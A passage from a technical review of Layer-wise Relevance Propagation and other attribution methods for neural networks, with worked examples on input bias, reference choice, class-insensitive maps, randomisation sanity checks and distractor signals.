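Kindermans and colleagues chose a drawing of a cat as the target for a handwritten digit and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient × input, LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients with either reference. PatternAttribution was the only attribution method they tested whose map did not show the cat.

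This attack is not very alarming, because the forger needs control of both the preprocessing and the bias terms, and anyone looking at the map would notice the cat in it. Kindermans and colleagues fairly reply that the equivalent would be harder to spot in audio or text. But the problem seems more serious when it arises without an attacker, because researchers code the same digits in different ways. Kindermans and colleagues used 0 to 1 for their first network, Montavon and colleagues used −0.5 to 1.5, and Ancona and colleagues used −1 to 1. Zero is black in the first coding, a quarter of the way from black to white in the second, and halfway in the third, so an LRP-0 map overlooks a different shade in each.

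One could argue that input invariance is too strict a requirement, because a method that measures contribution relative to zero should change its output when zero comes to mean something else. This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but the user still gets two explanations for the same picture and decision. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data to undo the shift, though they concede that this is no general solution. Normalising would make the maps agree with each other, but it wouldn't make them right, because the grey owls lost their scores in a network whose inputs were already normalised.

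### The bounded-input rule

LRP has had an answer to much of this since 2015. Montavon and colleagues derived a special rule for the pixel layer that uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take. Write w⁺ for max(w, 0) and w⁻ for min(w, 0). In place of the ordinary contribution, the rule uses

q_ik = (x_i − low_i) · w_ik⁺ + (x_i − high_i) · w_ik⁻

and then divides the relevance as usual:

R_i = Σ_k (q_ik / Σ_j q_jk) · R_k

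A pixel with a positive weight gets credit for being brighter than the darkest possible value, and one with a negative weight gets credit for being darker than the brightest possible value. In both cases q is zero or more, so if the relevance from the layer above is positive, no pixel gets a negative score.

On the original pixels of the three-pixel network, low is 0 and high is 1. Neuron h1 passes on a relevance of 2. For the first pixel, q is (1 − 0) · 2 = 2, and for the second it is (0.5 − 1) · (−2) = 1, so they receive 1.33 and 0.67. Neuron h2 passes on a relevance of 1. For the second pixel, q is (0.5 − 0) · 1 = 0.5, and for the black third pixel it is (0 − 1) · (−1) = 1, so they receive 0.33 and 0.67. The resulting map is (1.33, 1, 0.67), which sums to 3 and gives the black pixel a nonzero score.

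The map is also the same in all three codings. Subtracting 0.5 from the pixels moves the limits to −0.5 and 0.5 and leaves x − low and x − high unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues did not test this rule, but its formula implies that it passes their test if the user drops the bias terms and shifts the limits with the pixels. When the shift is the cat image, each pixel would need its own limits, because a single pair for the whole image would make the map depend on the shift again.

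Keeping the bias terms can also bring back the dependence on pixel shifts. For photographs, Montavon and colleagues added positive bias terms to the denominator, and shifting the pixels usually changes the bias terms. In the three-pixel network, adding them gives relevance scores of (1.33, 0.92, 0.5) and leaves 0.25 at the bias of h2.

The bounded-input rule still assigns zero relevance through some connections. A black pixel receives none through a positive weight, because x − low = 0, and a white pixel receives none through a negative weight, because x − high = 0. For example, the image (1, 0, 0) has a score of 4.5, with a relevance of 4 at h1 and 0.5 at h2. The second pixel, which is black, receives nothing from h2, where its weight is +1, but receives half of the relevance at h1, where its weight is −2. The full relevance map is (2, 2, 0.5).

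These zeros are easier to defend than the ones from LRP-0, because a black pixel with a positive weight contributes less to the neuron than any other shade would. The pixel's total relevance is zero only if this happens at every neuron that has relevance to pass to it. The first-layer filters of an image classifier normally have weights of both signs and overlap each pixel in several positions, so a total of zero is probably rare.

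### What the rule costs

Under the bounded-input rule, no single shade always scores zero, because the rule doesn't compare every pixel with the same reference value. In the image (1, 0.5, 0), it compares the grey second pixel with white for h1, where the pixel's weight is negative, and with black for h2. The pixel's score of 1 is 0.67 for being darker than white plus 0.33 for being brighter than black. The whole map therefore can't be read as a comparison with one alternative image, which is a problem for someone who wants to know what the network would have done otherwise.

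The rule also removes evidence against the class. Like the positive-only rule, it gives the second pixel a positive score, although that pixel lowers the class score. Montavon and colleagues wanted non-negative maps and acknowledge that this assumes a model without contradictory evidence. Ancona and colleagues object that the assumption fails on their tasks. When they covered pixels with negative scores, the class score rose, as expected if those pixels had been lowering it.

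The evidence that the rule works is mostly visual. Montavon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The maps from the bounded-input rule were somewhat blurred, but they covered the whole digit and lined up with it. For photographs, they used two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, applying the bounded-input rule to the first layer and the positive-only rule to all the layers above. In a picture of a volcano, relevance appeared on both sides of the mountain's outline. An edge detector depends on both sides of an edge, but a rule that multiplies by the pixel value would tend to favour the side whose shade is further from zero.

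In the supplement, however, Montavon and colleagues found that maps from the ordinary LRP rules were sharper than their own and had less of the grid pattern that convolutional networks can leave. They could not explain the advantage and left it to future work. Multiplying by the image may account for some of the sharpness, as Smilkov and colleagues suspected for gradient maps. If so, part of the apparent quality would come from the input bias.

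### When a hidden neuron is at zero

Changing the rule at the pixel layer helps only if relevance reaches that layer. The hidden-layer rules also multiply by the activation of the neuron receiving relevance, so an inactive neuron receives none and passes none on. This is harmless if inactivity means the neuron had no influence, but a network's output can also depend on a neuron being inactive.

Consider a network with a single pixel, which responds to darkness:

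h = ReLU(x − 0.2)

f = 1 − h

A black pixel gives h = 0 and a score of 1, while a white pixel gives h = 0.8 and a score of 0.2. The black pixel's score is high because the pixel is dark, but h contributes 0 to the output. Under LRP-0, the full relevance of 1 therefore stays with the output's bias term, and the pixel gets 0 whichever rule the user picks for the pixel layer. Dropping the bias term leaves the relevance undefined, because the denominator is then 0. The plain gradient is also 0, because this is another case of saturation.

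A classifier could detect a black square in a similar way, from the inactivity of neurons that respond to texture. That can't fully explain Brocki and Chung's experiment, because the square appeared in the saliency map once they removed the multiplication by the input. Some active path therefore connected the square to the score. LRP with the bounded-input rule would probably give the square some relevance, but only running it on their classifier could show how much.

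### Rules that ignore the pixel's value

The w² rule and the flat rule avoid the blind spot by leaving the pixel's value out of the pixel layer altogether. The formula for the w² rule is

R_i = Σ_k (w_ik² / Σ_j w_jk²) · R_k

In the three-pixel network, the two pixels connected to each hidden neuron have weights of equal size, so they split its relevance evenly. The map is (1, 1.5, 0.5) in every coding. The flat rule gives the same map if a weight of zero counts as no connection, and (1, 1, 1) if every pixel counts as connected to every neuron.

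With these rules, the picture influences the map only through the relevance of the neurons above. No shade is at a disadvantage, but the map can't distinguish between pixels that the same neuron weights equally, however much their values differ. On the paired digits, the w² maps were blurred and didn't quite line up with the strokes, while the bounded-input maps fitted better. This is a reason to prefer the bounded-input rule for photographs, where the limits of pixel values are known, and to keep the w² rule for measurements without natural limits.

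Samek and colleagues and *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* both recommend a special rule for the input layer, so that multiplication by the input does not bias the explanation. But not every standard recipe includes one. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison for use in geoscience, describes a composite that applies LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-β in the convolutional layers, and notes that the literature has suggested it as best practice. If LRP-β is used all the way down to the inputs, this composite still overlooks dark or zero-valued inputs. A variant adds the flat rule in the lowest layer or layers to let the user adjust the resolution of the heatmap, and as a side effect this removes the input bias.

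*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) also mentions the default of using the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, but this default doesn't specify a rule for the input layer. So if a paper says only that it used "a composite LRP rule", readers can't tell whether a zero in the map means anything. They also need to know the rule for the first layer and, if shifting the inputs changes that rule's results, which input value was encoded as zero.

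### Is zero the right score for a black pixel?

Defenders of LRP can also deny that assigning zero relevance to a black pixel is an error. A contribution is always measured against some alternative, and if that alternative is a black image, a pixel that is already black contributes nothing.

Ancona and colleagues give an example from finance. A model predicts the capital that two investments will yield in ten years:

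C = 1.05 · x1 + 10 · x2

Someone who invests 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second ends up with 115,000, with 105,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second. If they had put nothing into the second, they would have earned nothing from it, and a contribution of zero would be correct because zero dollars means that no money was invested.

For most networks, somebody has to decide what absence means. People judge a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, but a trained network has no way to run without one of its inputs. It needs some value there. Ancona and colleagues point out that this value must come from the same range as real inputs, so a real input that happens to have it looks just like a missing one. They read both gradient × input and LRP as using zero for this purpose without saying so. (They mean LRP-ε, the version they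 study.)

Ancona and colleagues call the choice of zero reasonable, although arbitrary, because zero tends to be neutral. In a network without bias terms whose activation functions pass through the origin, an input of all zeros gives every class a score of zero. With bias terms, the scores are often still close to zero. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf object that zero, the root point behind LRP-0, is not in general a valid root. In the three-pixel network, a root would require h2 to equal 0, but its bias term makes it 0.5 for a black image.

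Neutrality alone doesn't determine which reference image to use. A uniform image of any shade gives the three-pixel network a score of 0.5, so black, mid-grey and white are equally neutral. The three LRP-0 maps in the table of codings use these references, and each map adds up to 2.5, the difference between 3 and 0.5. Nothing in the network makes one reference a better choice than the others. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) makes neutrality, which it calls "basic missingness", only the minimum condition for a reference image. It rejects black, blurred and noisy images in medical work because they look nothing like real data, and it argues for counterfactual references instead.

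The defence works best when zero stands for nothing, as with money or the empty background of a digit coded from 0 to 1, but it fails when zero carries information. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of 0. A good model would predict high risk because that level is fatal, but a method with zero as its reference would give blood sugar no importance. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) makes the same point about tabular data in general, and reports that the choice of reference can dramatically change the quality of the results.

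*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses a photograph of a black camera, whose black pixels almost surely helped the network recognise it. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rules out a black reference for skin cancer, because black is strongly associated with melanoma and the lesion itself would get no importance. It notes that black is a common reference for photographs of the retina. These examples concern Integrated Gradients, which multiplies by the difference between the image and its reference. They also apply to LRP-0, which has the same factor with the reference fixed at zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that scores from a zero reference conflate "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

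Users of Integrated Gradients at least have to choose a reference. With LRP-0, LRP-ε, LRP-β or LRP-γ at the pixel layer, the preprocessing determines the reference, and people usually pick the preprocessing to help the network train.

Sturmfels and colleagues looked for something better than a constant colour, and each alternative had a drawback:

- The valid image furthest from the input never matches a pixel's own value, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it hardly represents absence.
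- A blurred copy of the input favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change.
- Random noise matches some pixels by chance.
- Averaging over many real images from the training set avoids a single blind colour, but the result takes more samples to settle.

They tested several of these by deleting the top-ranked pixels and did not find a best one. The first resembles the bounded-input rule, which also uses the extremes of the pixel range. But that rule picks the extreme by the sign of the weight, separately for each neuron, rather than by the pixel's value.

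Averaging over references does not help LRP-0, because the average of several maps is just the map for the average reference. This is because each map is the gradient times the distance from the reference, and the gradient is the same for every coding. In the three-pixel network, the mean of the black, mid-grey and white maps is (2, 0, 0.5), which is identical to the mid-grey map and still assigns zero to the grey pixel.

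## Do LRP maps depend on the class and on the later layers?

Input bias arises at the pixel end of the backward pass, and a second problem arises at the output end. Some modified backpropagation methods highlight an image's prominent features regardless of the network's output, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, give an example with the positive-only rule. They computed VGG16's maps of one photograph for two classes, Persian cat and King Charles spaniel, and scaled both to run from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of the difference between the maps was 0.000371.

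An LRP map that barely changes with the class can't show why the network scored one class above another, even if the map is clean, stable and specific to the photograph. It must also depend little on the last layers, since those layers turn shared features into separate class scores.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this fault. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The second trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. If the maps hardly differ, the method can't help find errors in the model or show how it relates images to labels.

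Gradient maps changed a lot in both tests. Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed when the weights were randomised, and on the network with shuffled labels they still marked plausible parts of the digits. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had made the Guided Backpropagation maps look more constant than they were. But in their own runs, the map still did not change when they randomised the last layer.

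In the gradient × input map for a photograph of a bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the maps before and after randomization also stayed high, but when the signs were kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues did not run LRP, but they note its link to gradient × input. Their mixed result therefore also applies to LRP-0, and to LRP-ε when ε is tiny, but it is not evidence about the positive-only rule.

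### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why Guided Backpropagation fails. They start with a small network whose weights are all random. It has one convolutional layer, whose filters each process small patches of the image, followed by a ReLU and a layer that outputs class scores.

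For each patch, Guided Backpropagation adds up the filters that were active there and have a positive weight to the chosen class. The random filters point in all directions, but a filter is active only if it points to the same side as the patch. The average of the active filters therefore points along the patch itself. Putting the patches back together gives

map(x) ≈ x

for every class. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that a number of filters on the order of a thousand is enough to bring the error below 0.1.

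The gradient also uses the filters with negative weights to the class. In a random network, positive and negative weights cancel on average, so the gradient map is pure noise. That is reasonable for a network that has learned nothing, whereas Guided Backpropagation returns a recognisable picture.

Nie and colleagues extended the result to deeper random networks and saw similar behaviour in a trained VGG16. With a photograph of a tabby cat, the gradient map changed greatly from class to class, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

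The proofs cover the gradient, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, but not LRP. They give reason to suspect any rule that discards negative values during the backward pass. But LRP's positive-only rule divides relevance into fractions instead of adding up filters, so showing that it is flawed requires a separate argument.

### Multiplying non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues give that argument using the matrix form of LRP, which has one matrix per layer and one column of fractions per neuron. Under the positive-only rule, no fraction is negative.

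The relevance that reaches the layer below is then a mixture of the matrix's columns, with no negative weights in the mixture. A mixture of two columns always points somewhere between them. The next layer mixes these mixtures, so the possible directions form a cone that can only stay the same or get narrower. In the limit the cone closes to a single direction. The whole product then has rank one, which means that it has the form

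C = c γᵀ

where c is a fixed pattern over the pixels and γ is a list of weights for the starting neurons. Starting from any relevance vector v gives

C v = (γᵀv) · c

The class determines v, and v affects only the number γᵀv, which scales the whole map or flips its sign. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so the viewer sees the same pattern for every class.

Suppose every layer has two neurons and passes relevance down through the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The first neuron passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 per cent to the second. Class A starts with one unit of relevance on the first neuron, and class B with one unit on the second.

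| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B | Difference in first entry | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 | 0.999 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.002 | 0.99999 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so after five layers it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. Both classes end near (0.57, 0.43). (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.)

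In a real network the fractions depend on the activations, so the shared pattern differs from image to image. Such maps are probably convincing because each one fits its own image.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit, and it excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. Two columns are at right angles when their neurons pass relevance to entirely different inputs. This happens in the three-pixel network under the positive-only rule, because h1 passes everything to the first pixel and h2 passes everything to the second. If the network had a second class score, g = h1 + 2·h2, its map would be (1, 2, 0), while the map for f is (2, 1, 0), so the maps would still distinguish the two classes.

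Fully connected layers meet the conditions. In convolutional layers, neighbouring neurons share inputs but distant ones do not, so the mixture of features at each location converges sooner than the distribution of relevance over the whole image does.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. Sixt and colleagues simulated the convergence with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG16. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product were identical to within rounding error.

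### Measuring convergence in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in trained networks by replacing the relevance at a high layer with random numbers and running the rest of the backward pass. They repeated this with a second set of random numbers and computed the cosine similarity between the two results at each lower layer. The similarity should stay low if the layers in between pass on information about the starting relevance. They used 200 ImageNet images with five random vectors each.

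On VGG16 and ResNet-50, the similarity rose to at least 0.99 for nearly every modified backpropagation method tested. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and LRP-0, which is classed in the paper as a gradient method. The positive-only rule was among the fastest to converge. Even in a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, its median similarity was within a millionth of 1.

A similarity of 0.99 alone would be weaker evidence than it sounds. In the two-neuron example, it corresponds to a difference of about 0.07 between the classes, which a viewer might still notice. For convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues also computed the similarity separately at each position. A high value means that the mixture of features at each position no longer depends on the start, but the total relevance at each position still might.

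Their comparison of finished maps closes most of this gap. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The randomisation test divided the methods into the same two groups.

DeepLIFT passes down differences between the activations for an image and those for a reference image. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight turns one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT also converged. Without the exchange, a product of non-negative matrices propagates the positive relevance. Negative relevance behaves the same way, because the product of two matrices with no positive entries has no negative entries.

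Negative fractions in LRP-β can also prevent convergence, but only if β is large. With β = 1, the most common setting, the rule still converged. With β = 4, it converged less on VGG16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

### The cost of positive-only propagation

In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) isolated the effect of discarding negative values by comparing methods that discard them with counterparts that keep them. For LRP, they compared the two extremes of LRP-γ, which are LRP-0 and the positive-only rule.

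They ran two tests on VGG16. The first correlated the map for the highest-scoring class with the map for the lowest-scoring class, for each photograph in PASCAL VOC07. The second was a pointing game with two versions, on photographs with objects of several classes. In the ordinary version, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on an object of the class it explains. The restricted version uses only the map for the top class and checks it against the objects of every class. If a method's maps don't depend on the class, its accuracy should be about the same in both versions.

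| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing game, % | Restricted game, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| LRP-0 | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 |
| Positive-only | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| Rectified Gradient, both signs | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |

These results agree with those of Sixt and colleagues, although the measures differ. The positive-only rule gives almost the same map for the classes the network ranks most and least likely. LRP-0 does better, but its accuracy drops by only 7 percentage points in the restricted game, so its highest value often falls on the same object whichever class it explains. Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge that even plain gradients seem not to depend on the class in many images.

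LRP's good results on the CLEVR scenes, probably obtained with the positive-only rule, don't necessarily contradict this. The question about each scene is one of the network's inputs, so it changes the activations during the forward pass. A map can reflect the question through those activations even if it doesn't depend on which answer the user chooses to explain.

The positive-only rule loses class information for the same reason that it reduces noise. If a layer with two neurons has columns (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b), it multiplies the difference between two starting points by a − b. When all the fractions lie between 0 and 1, this factor has absolute value at most 1, so the layer can't amplify random disturbances or the difference between cat and dog.

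With signed fractions, the factor can be larger. For columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2), it is 3, so after five layers class A gives (122, −121) and class B gives (−121, 122). In LRP-0, the same multiplication that preserves this class information also amplifies noise. Moving 0.01 of the starting relevance from one neuron to the other would change each entry by 2.43.

The compromise also appears at intermediate settings. When Maess and colleagues raised γ from 0.005 to 0.3, this removed the noise and much of the difference between the maps for different classes, so the maps begin to lose class information at ordinary values of γ.

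The compromise can be worse for some methods than for others. When Khakzar and colleagues changed Rectified Gradient to pass large values of either sign, its maps depended more on the class, and its accuracy in the pointing game rose from 51.2 to 59.5 per cent.

### Subtracting the other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already concluded that LRP maps do not discriminate between classes. Their remedy, contrastive LRP, computes one map for the chosen class and another for its opposite, which *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) calls a "dual virtual concept". In the version that Sixt and colleagues describe, the second map starts from the scores of all the other classes. Each map is divided by its sum, and then

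contrastive map = max(0, map for the class − map for the others)

In the two-neuron example, subtracting B from A after five layers leaves (0.002, −0.002), and taking the maximum with zero gives (0.002, 0). Once the software has stretched the colours, the first input is bright and the second is dark. This is correct, since class A favours the first input slightly more. But the contrast is based on only about a quarter of one per cent of the relevance, and the rest was the same for both classes.

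Gu and colleagues report that contrastive LRP gives better explanations than LRP, both by eye and by their quantitative measures. Sixt and colleagues object that subtracting one map from another does not prevent the convergence. Both can be right, because a small difference between the two maps can be informative if it is larger than their errors. Sixt and colleagues also dispute Gu and colleagues' claim that missing ReLU masks and pooling switches cause the lack of class sensitivity.

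*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes another problem, with an example in which penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of a neuron that matters to the target class, so the map marks the wrong input. This can happen whenever classes share features. Suppose the target class has a relevance of 0.6 on fur and 0.4 on ears, and the other classes together have 0.8 and 0.2. Subtracting gives −0.2 and 0.2, so the contrastive map shows only the ears, although the fur contributed more to the score. That is a sensible answer to "why this class and not the others?", but the map no longer divides up the class score.

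Contrastive Excitation Backprop makes a similar correction earlier in the backward pass. In the final fully connected layer, it subtracts a second matrix of fractions computed from the negated weights, which introduces negative values. Sixt and colleagues agree that this makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but they expect the effect to vanish if more fully connected layers with the positive-only rule follow.

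### Signed rules near the output

Defenders of LRP can reply that people seldom use the positive-only rule in every layer. They usually use LRP-0 or LRP-ε near the output, where the network separates the classes, so the relevance that enters the convolutional layers still has positive and negative values and contains class information.

Sixt and colleagues tested this with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-β in the convolutional layers, using β = 0 and β = 1. On VGG16, the map still depended partly on the later layers. The relevance did not converge in the fully connected layers, and randomising the weights changed the map. But convergence began in the convolutional layers, where LRP-β was applied. The later layers could strengthen or weaken some regions of the map but could not select different details within a region.

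That may be enough to show whether the network relied on the cat or the dog, but it isn't enough to show which features of the cat mattered.

On ResNet-50, the recipe did not prevent convergence over the whole image. This network averages each feature over all positions just before its single fully connected layer, so the backward pass starts with the same relevance vector at every position. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix relevance across most of it.

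The reply is stronger for recipes that Sixt and colleagues did not test, such as LRP-γ with a small γ or a recipe that extends LRP-ε into the topmost convolutional layers. Both keep negative fractions for longer, so their maps should depend more on the class. The results of Maess and colleagues support this for small γ. A user can check any particular recipe by comparing its maps for two classes on the same image.

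### Do randomisation tests reward noise?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defend LRP by criticising the test that randomises the network. They first point out that its results conflict with those of a test that covers the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on the first test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on the second.

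One reason, they argue, is that the test favours noisy maps. SSIM compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A "method" that returned new random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent result. In the supplement, Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared error. After they scaled every map to a mean square of 1, two unrelated maps with an average of zero would have a mean squared error of 2. Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps came close to that value, which suggests that noise accounts for much of their success.

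Binder and colleagues also argue that a randomised network still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of upper layers can make the score depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank whether or not the upper layers are randomised. In residual networks, the skip connections also carry activations past the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in ResNet-34, the new class scores correlated with the old ones, and the part of the LRP map that came through the skip connection hardly changed.

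Strong activations also tend to stay influential, so regions that contain them will usually dominate the map whatever the upper layers do. For example, two groups might have the same number of activations and random weights, with every activation in the stronger group at least ten times as large as any in the weaker one. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weaker group's contribution exceeds it is at most about 3 per cent.

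Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but can't rank methods. The argument about noise is convincing, and it also applies to comparisons between classes. LRP-0's correlation of 0.59 may be lower than the positive-only rule's partly because LRP-0 maps are noisy, not because they contain more information about the class.

But this doesn't explain why the positive-only maps for two very different classes have a correlation of 0.99, since those maps have little noise. The argument about strong activations doesn't explain it either, because it concerns the size of a contribution, not its sign. Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so a strongly active feature may count for one class and against another. LRP-0 can show this difference by changing the sign, but the positive-only rule leaves out the negative contribution.

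The covering test is also poor evidence on this point. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so a map that marks the most prominent object will score well even if it does not depend on the class. Binder and colleagues repeated the test on MSCOCO, whose photographs contain several kinds of object, but they explained only the highest-scoring class, which is likely to belong to a prominent object. Guided Backpropagation scores well in their test although it gives nearly the same map for every class, so the test evidently does not penalise this fault.

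### Is it because the weights' size doesn't matter?

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* offers another explanation for why randomisation has little effect on LRP maps, based on its limits on the values of LRP-β, which do not depend on the size of the weights.

This explanation seems incomplete. Randomising a layer changes the proportions between weights as well as their size, and the fractions in LRP-β depend on those proportions. Maps can also change a lot within a limit on their values, since (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both fall within the limits for the positive-only rule. LRP-0 is a counterexample, because its fractions don't depend on the overall size of a neuron's weights either, yet it does not converge. The 2023 experiments also scaled all maps to a common size before comparing them, which removes most of the effect the weights' size could have.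 Independence from the weights' size may help keep a map's values in a steady range, but the rank-one argument better explains why the pattern stays the same.

### Could multiplication by the input explain the results?

Brocki and Chung suggest a simpler cause, the multiplication by the input. If a method multiplies its result by the image, the image will be visible in the map even when the network is random. For the image (1, 0.5, 0), a random gradient of (0.3, −0.8, 0.6) gives (0.3, −0.4, 0), and the black pixel gets zero whatever the gradient is.

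Adebayo and colleagues tested this by multiplying images by random vectors instead of the gradient. The image's structure dominated the product, especially when many pixels were zero, as in handwritten digits on a black background. This probably explains why the bird's outline survived in the gradient × input maps while the signs became random, and the same should hold for LRP-0.

Correlations reported by Khakzar and colleagues give a rough idea of how much multiplying by the input matters. The correlation between maps for different classes is 0.44 for the gradient, 0.59 for LRP-0, which adds the multiplication, and 0.99 for the positive-only rule, which also involves the pixel values. Most of the increase therefore comes from leaving out negative contributions. Guided Backpropagation also reaches 0.99, without multiplying by the input. Sixt and colleagues found that the relevance vectors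 already align in the hidden layers, before the pixel values enter the calculation. A special rule for the pixel layer can therefore remove the input bias without restoring the class information already lost in the layers above.

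## Does LRP separate signal from distractors in the data?

Even a map that depends on the right class can give high scores to inputs that carry no information about that class. This third kind of noise comes from the data, because a model sometimes needs an uninformative input to remove unwanted variation from an informative one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but is equally common at all ages. Normal blood pressure also depends on age, so a good model subtracts what is normal for the patient's age. Age improves the model's predictions even though it can't predict the disease alone. Statisticians call an input like age a suppressor variable. The literature on LRP calls the unwanted variation a distractor.

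### A model that subtracts the distractor

Let s be the signal and d the distractor, and give a model two inputs:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The model f = x1 − x2 recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so LRP-0 gives the map (s + d, −d). The table compares the rules for two cases with the same signal, s = 1. For the bounded-input rule, the input range is −5 to 5.

| Rule | d = 3, inputs (4, 3) | d = −2, inputs (−1, −2) |
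|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (4, −3) | (−1, 2) |
| LRP-β, β = 1 | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (1.6, −0.6) | (−0.33, 1.33) |
| Positive-only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Bounded-input | (0.82, 0.18) | (0.36, 0.64) |
| w² rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The output is 1 in both cases and only the distractor differs, but every map except the w² rule's changes. The positive-only rule happens to be right for d = 3, but for d = −2 it gives all the relevance to x2, which carries no information about s. The bounded-input rule, which removes most of the input bias, doesn't solve this problem. The w² rule's map stays the same only because the rule ignores the input values, and it still gives half the relevance to x2.

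Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, split the LRP-0 map of a linear model into a signal part and a distractor part. For d = 3, this gives

(4, −3) = (1, 0) + (3, −3)

The entries of the distractor part add up to zero, so the distractor cancels in the forward pass. A map shows the two entries separately, so they don't cancel there. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of LRP-0 maps to these uncancelled entries. If so, some neurons with contributions like +100 and −99 are removing a distractor. LRP-γ and the positive-only rule shrink the uncancelled entries, but neither can identify which input holds the signal.

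### Why the weights don't point along the signal

Kindermans and colleagues show that even in a linear model, the signal cannot be found by looking at the weights. In their example, a change in the signal s moves the inputs in the direction (1, 0), and a change in the distractor d moves them in the direction (1, 1). For the model to ignore the distractor, its weight vector must be at right angles to (1, 1), and therefore a multiple of (1, −1), which is not the signal's direction.

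The distractor therefore fixes the direction of the weights. If d entered x2 at double strength, the weights would become (1, −0.5), although the signal had not changed. If instead half of the signal also appeared in x2, the weights would become (2, −2), in the same direction as before. You can't tell from the weights alone where the signal is, and knowing the values of x1 and x2 for one example doesn't help. Haufe and colleagues add that the same weights could belong to a model that combines two independent pieces of evidence, in which case both x1 and x2 should receive a score.

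How much this matters depends on the data. If the noise is independent in every input, no weights can cancel it, and the smallest weight vector that extracts the signal points in the signal's direction.

### Learning the signal from data

PatternAttribution, the remedy that Kindermans and colleagues propose, estimates the signal direction from training data. For a linear neuron with output y, the estimate is

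a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

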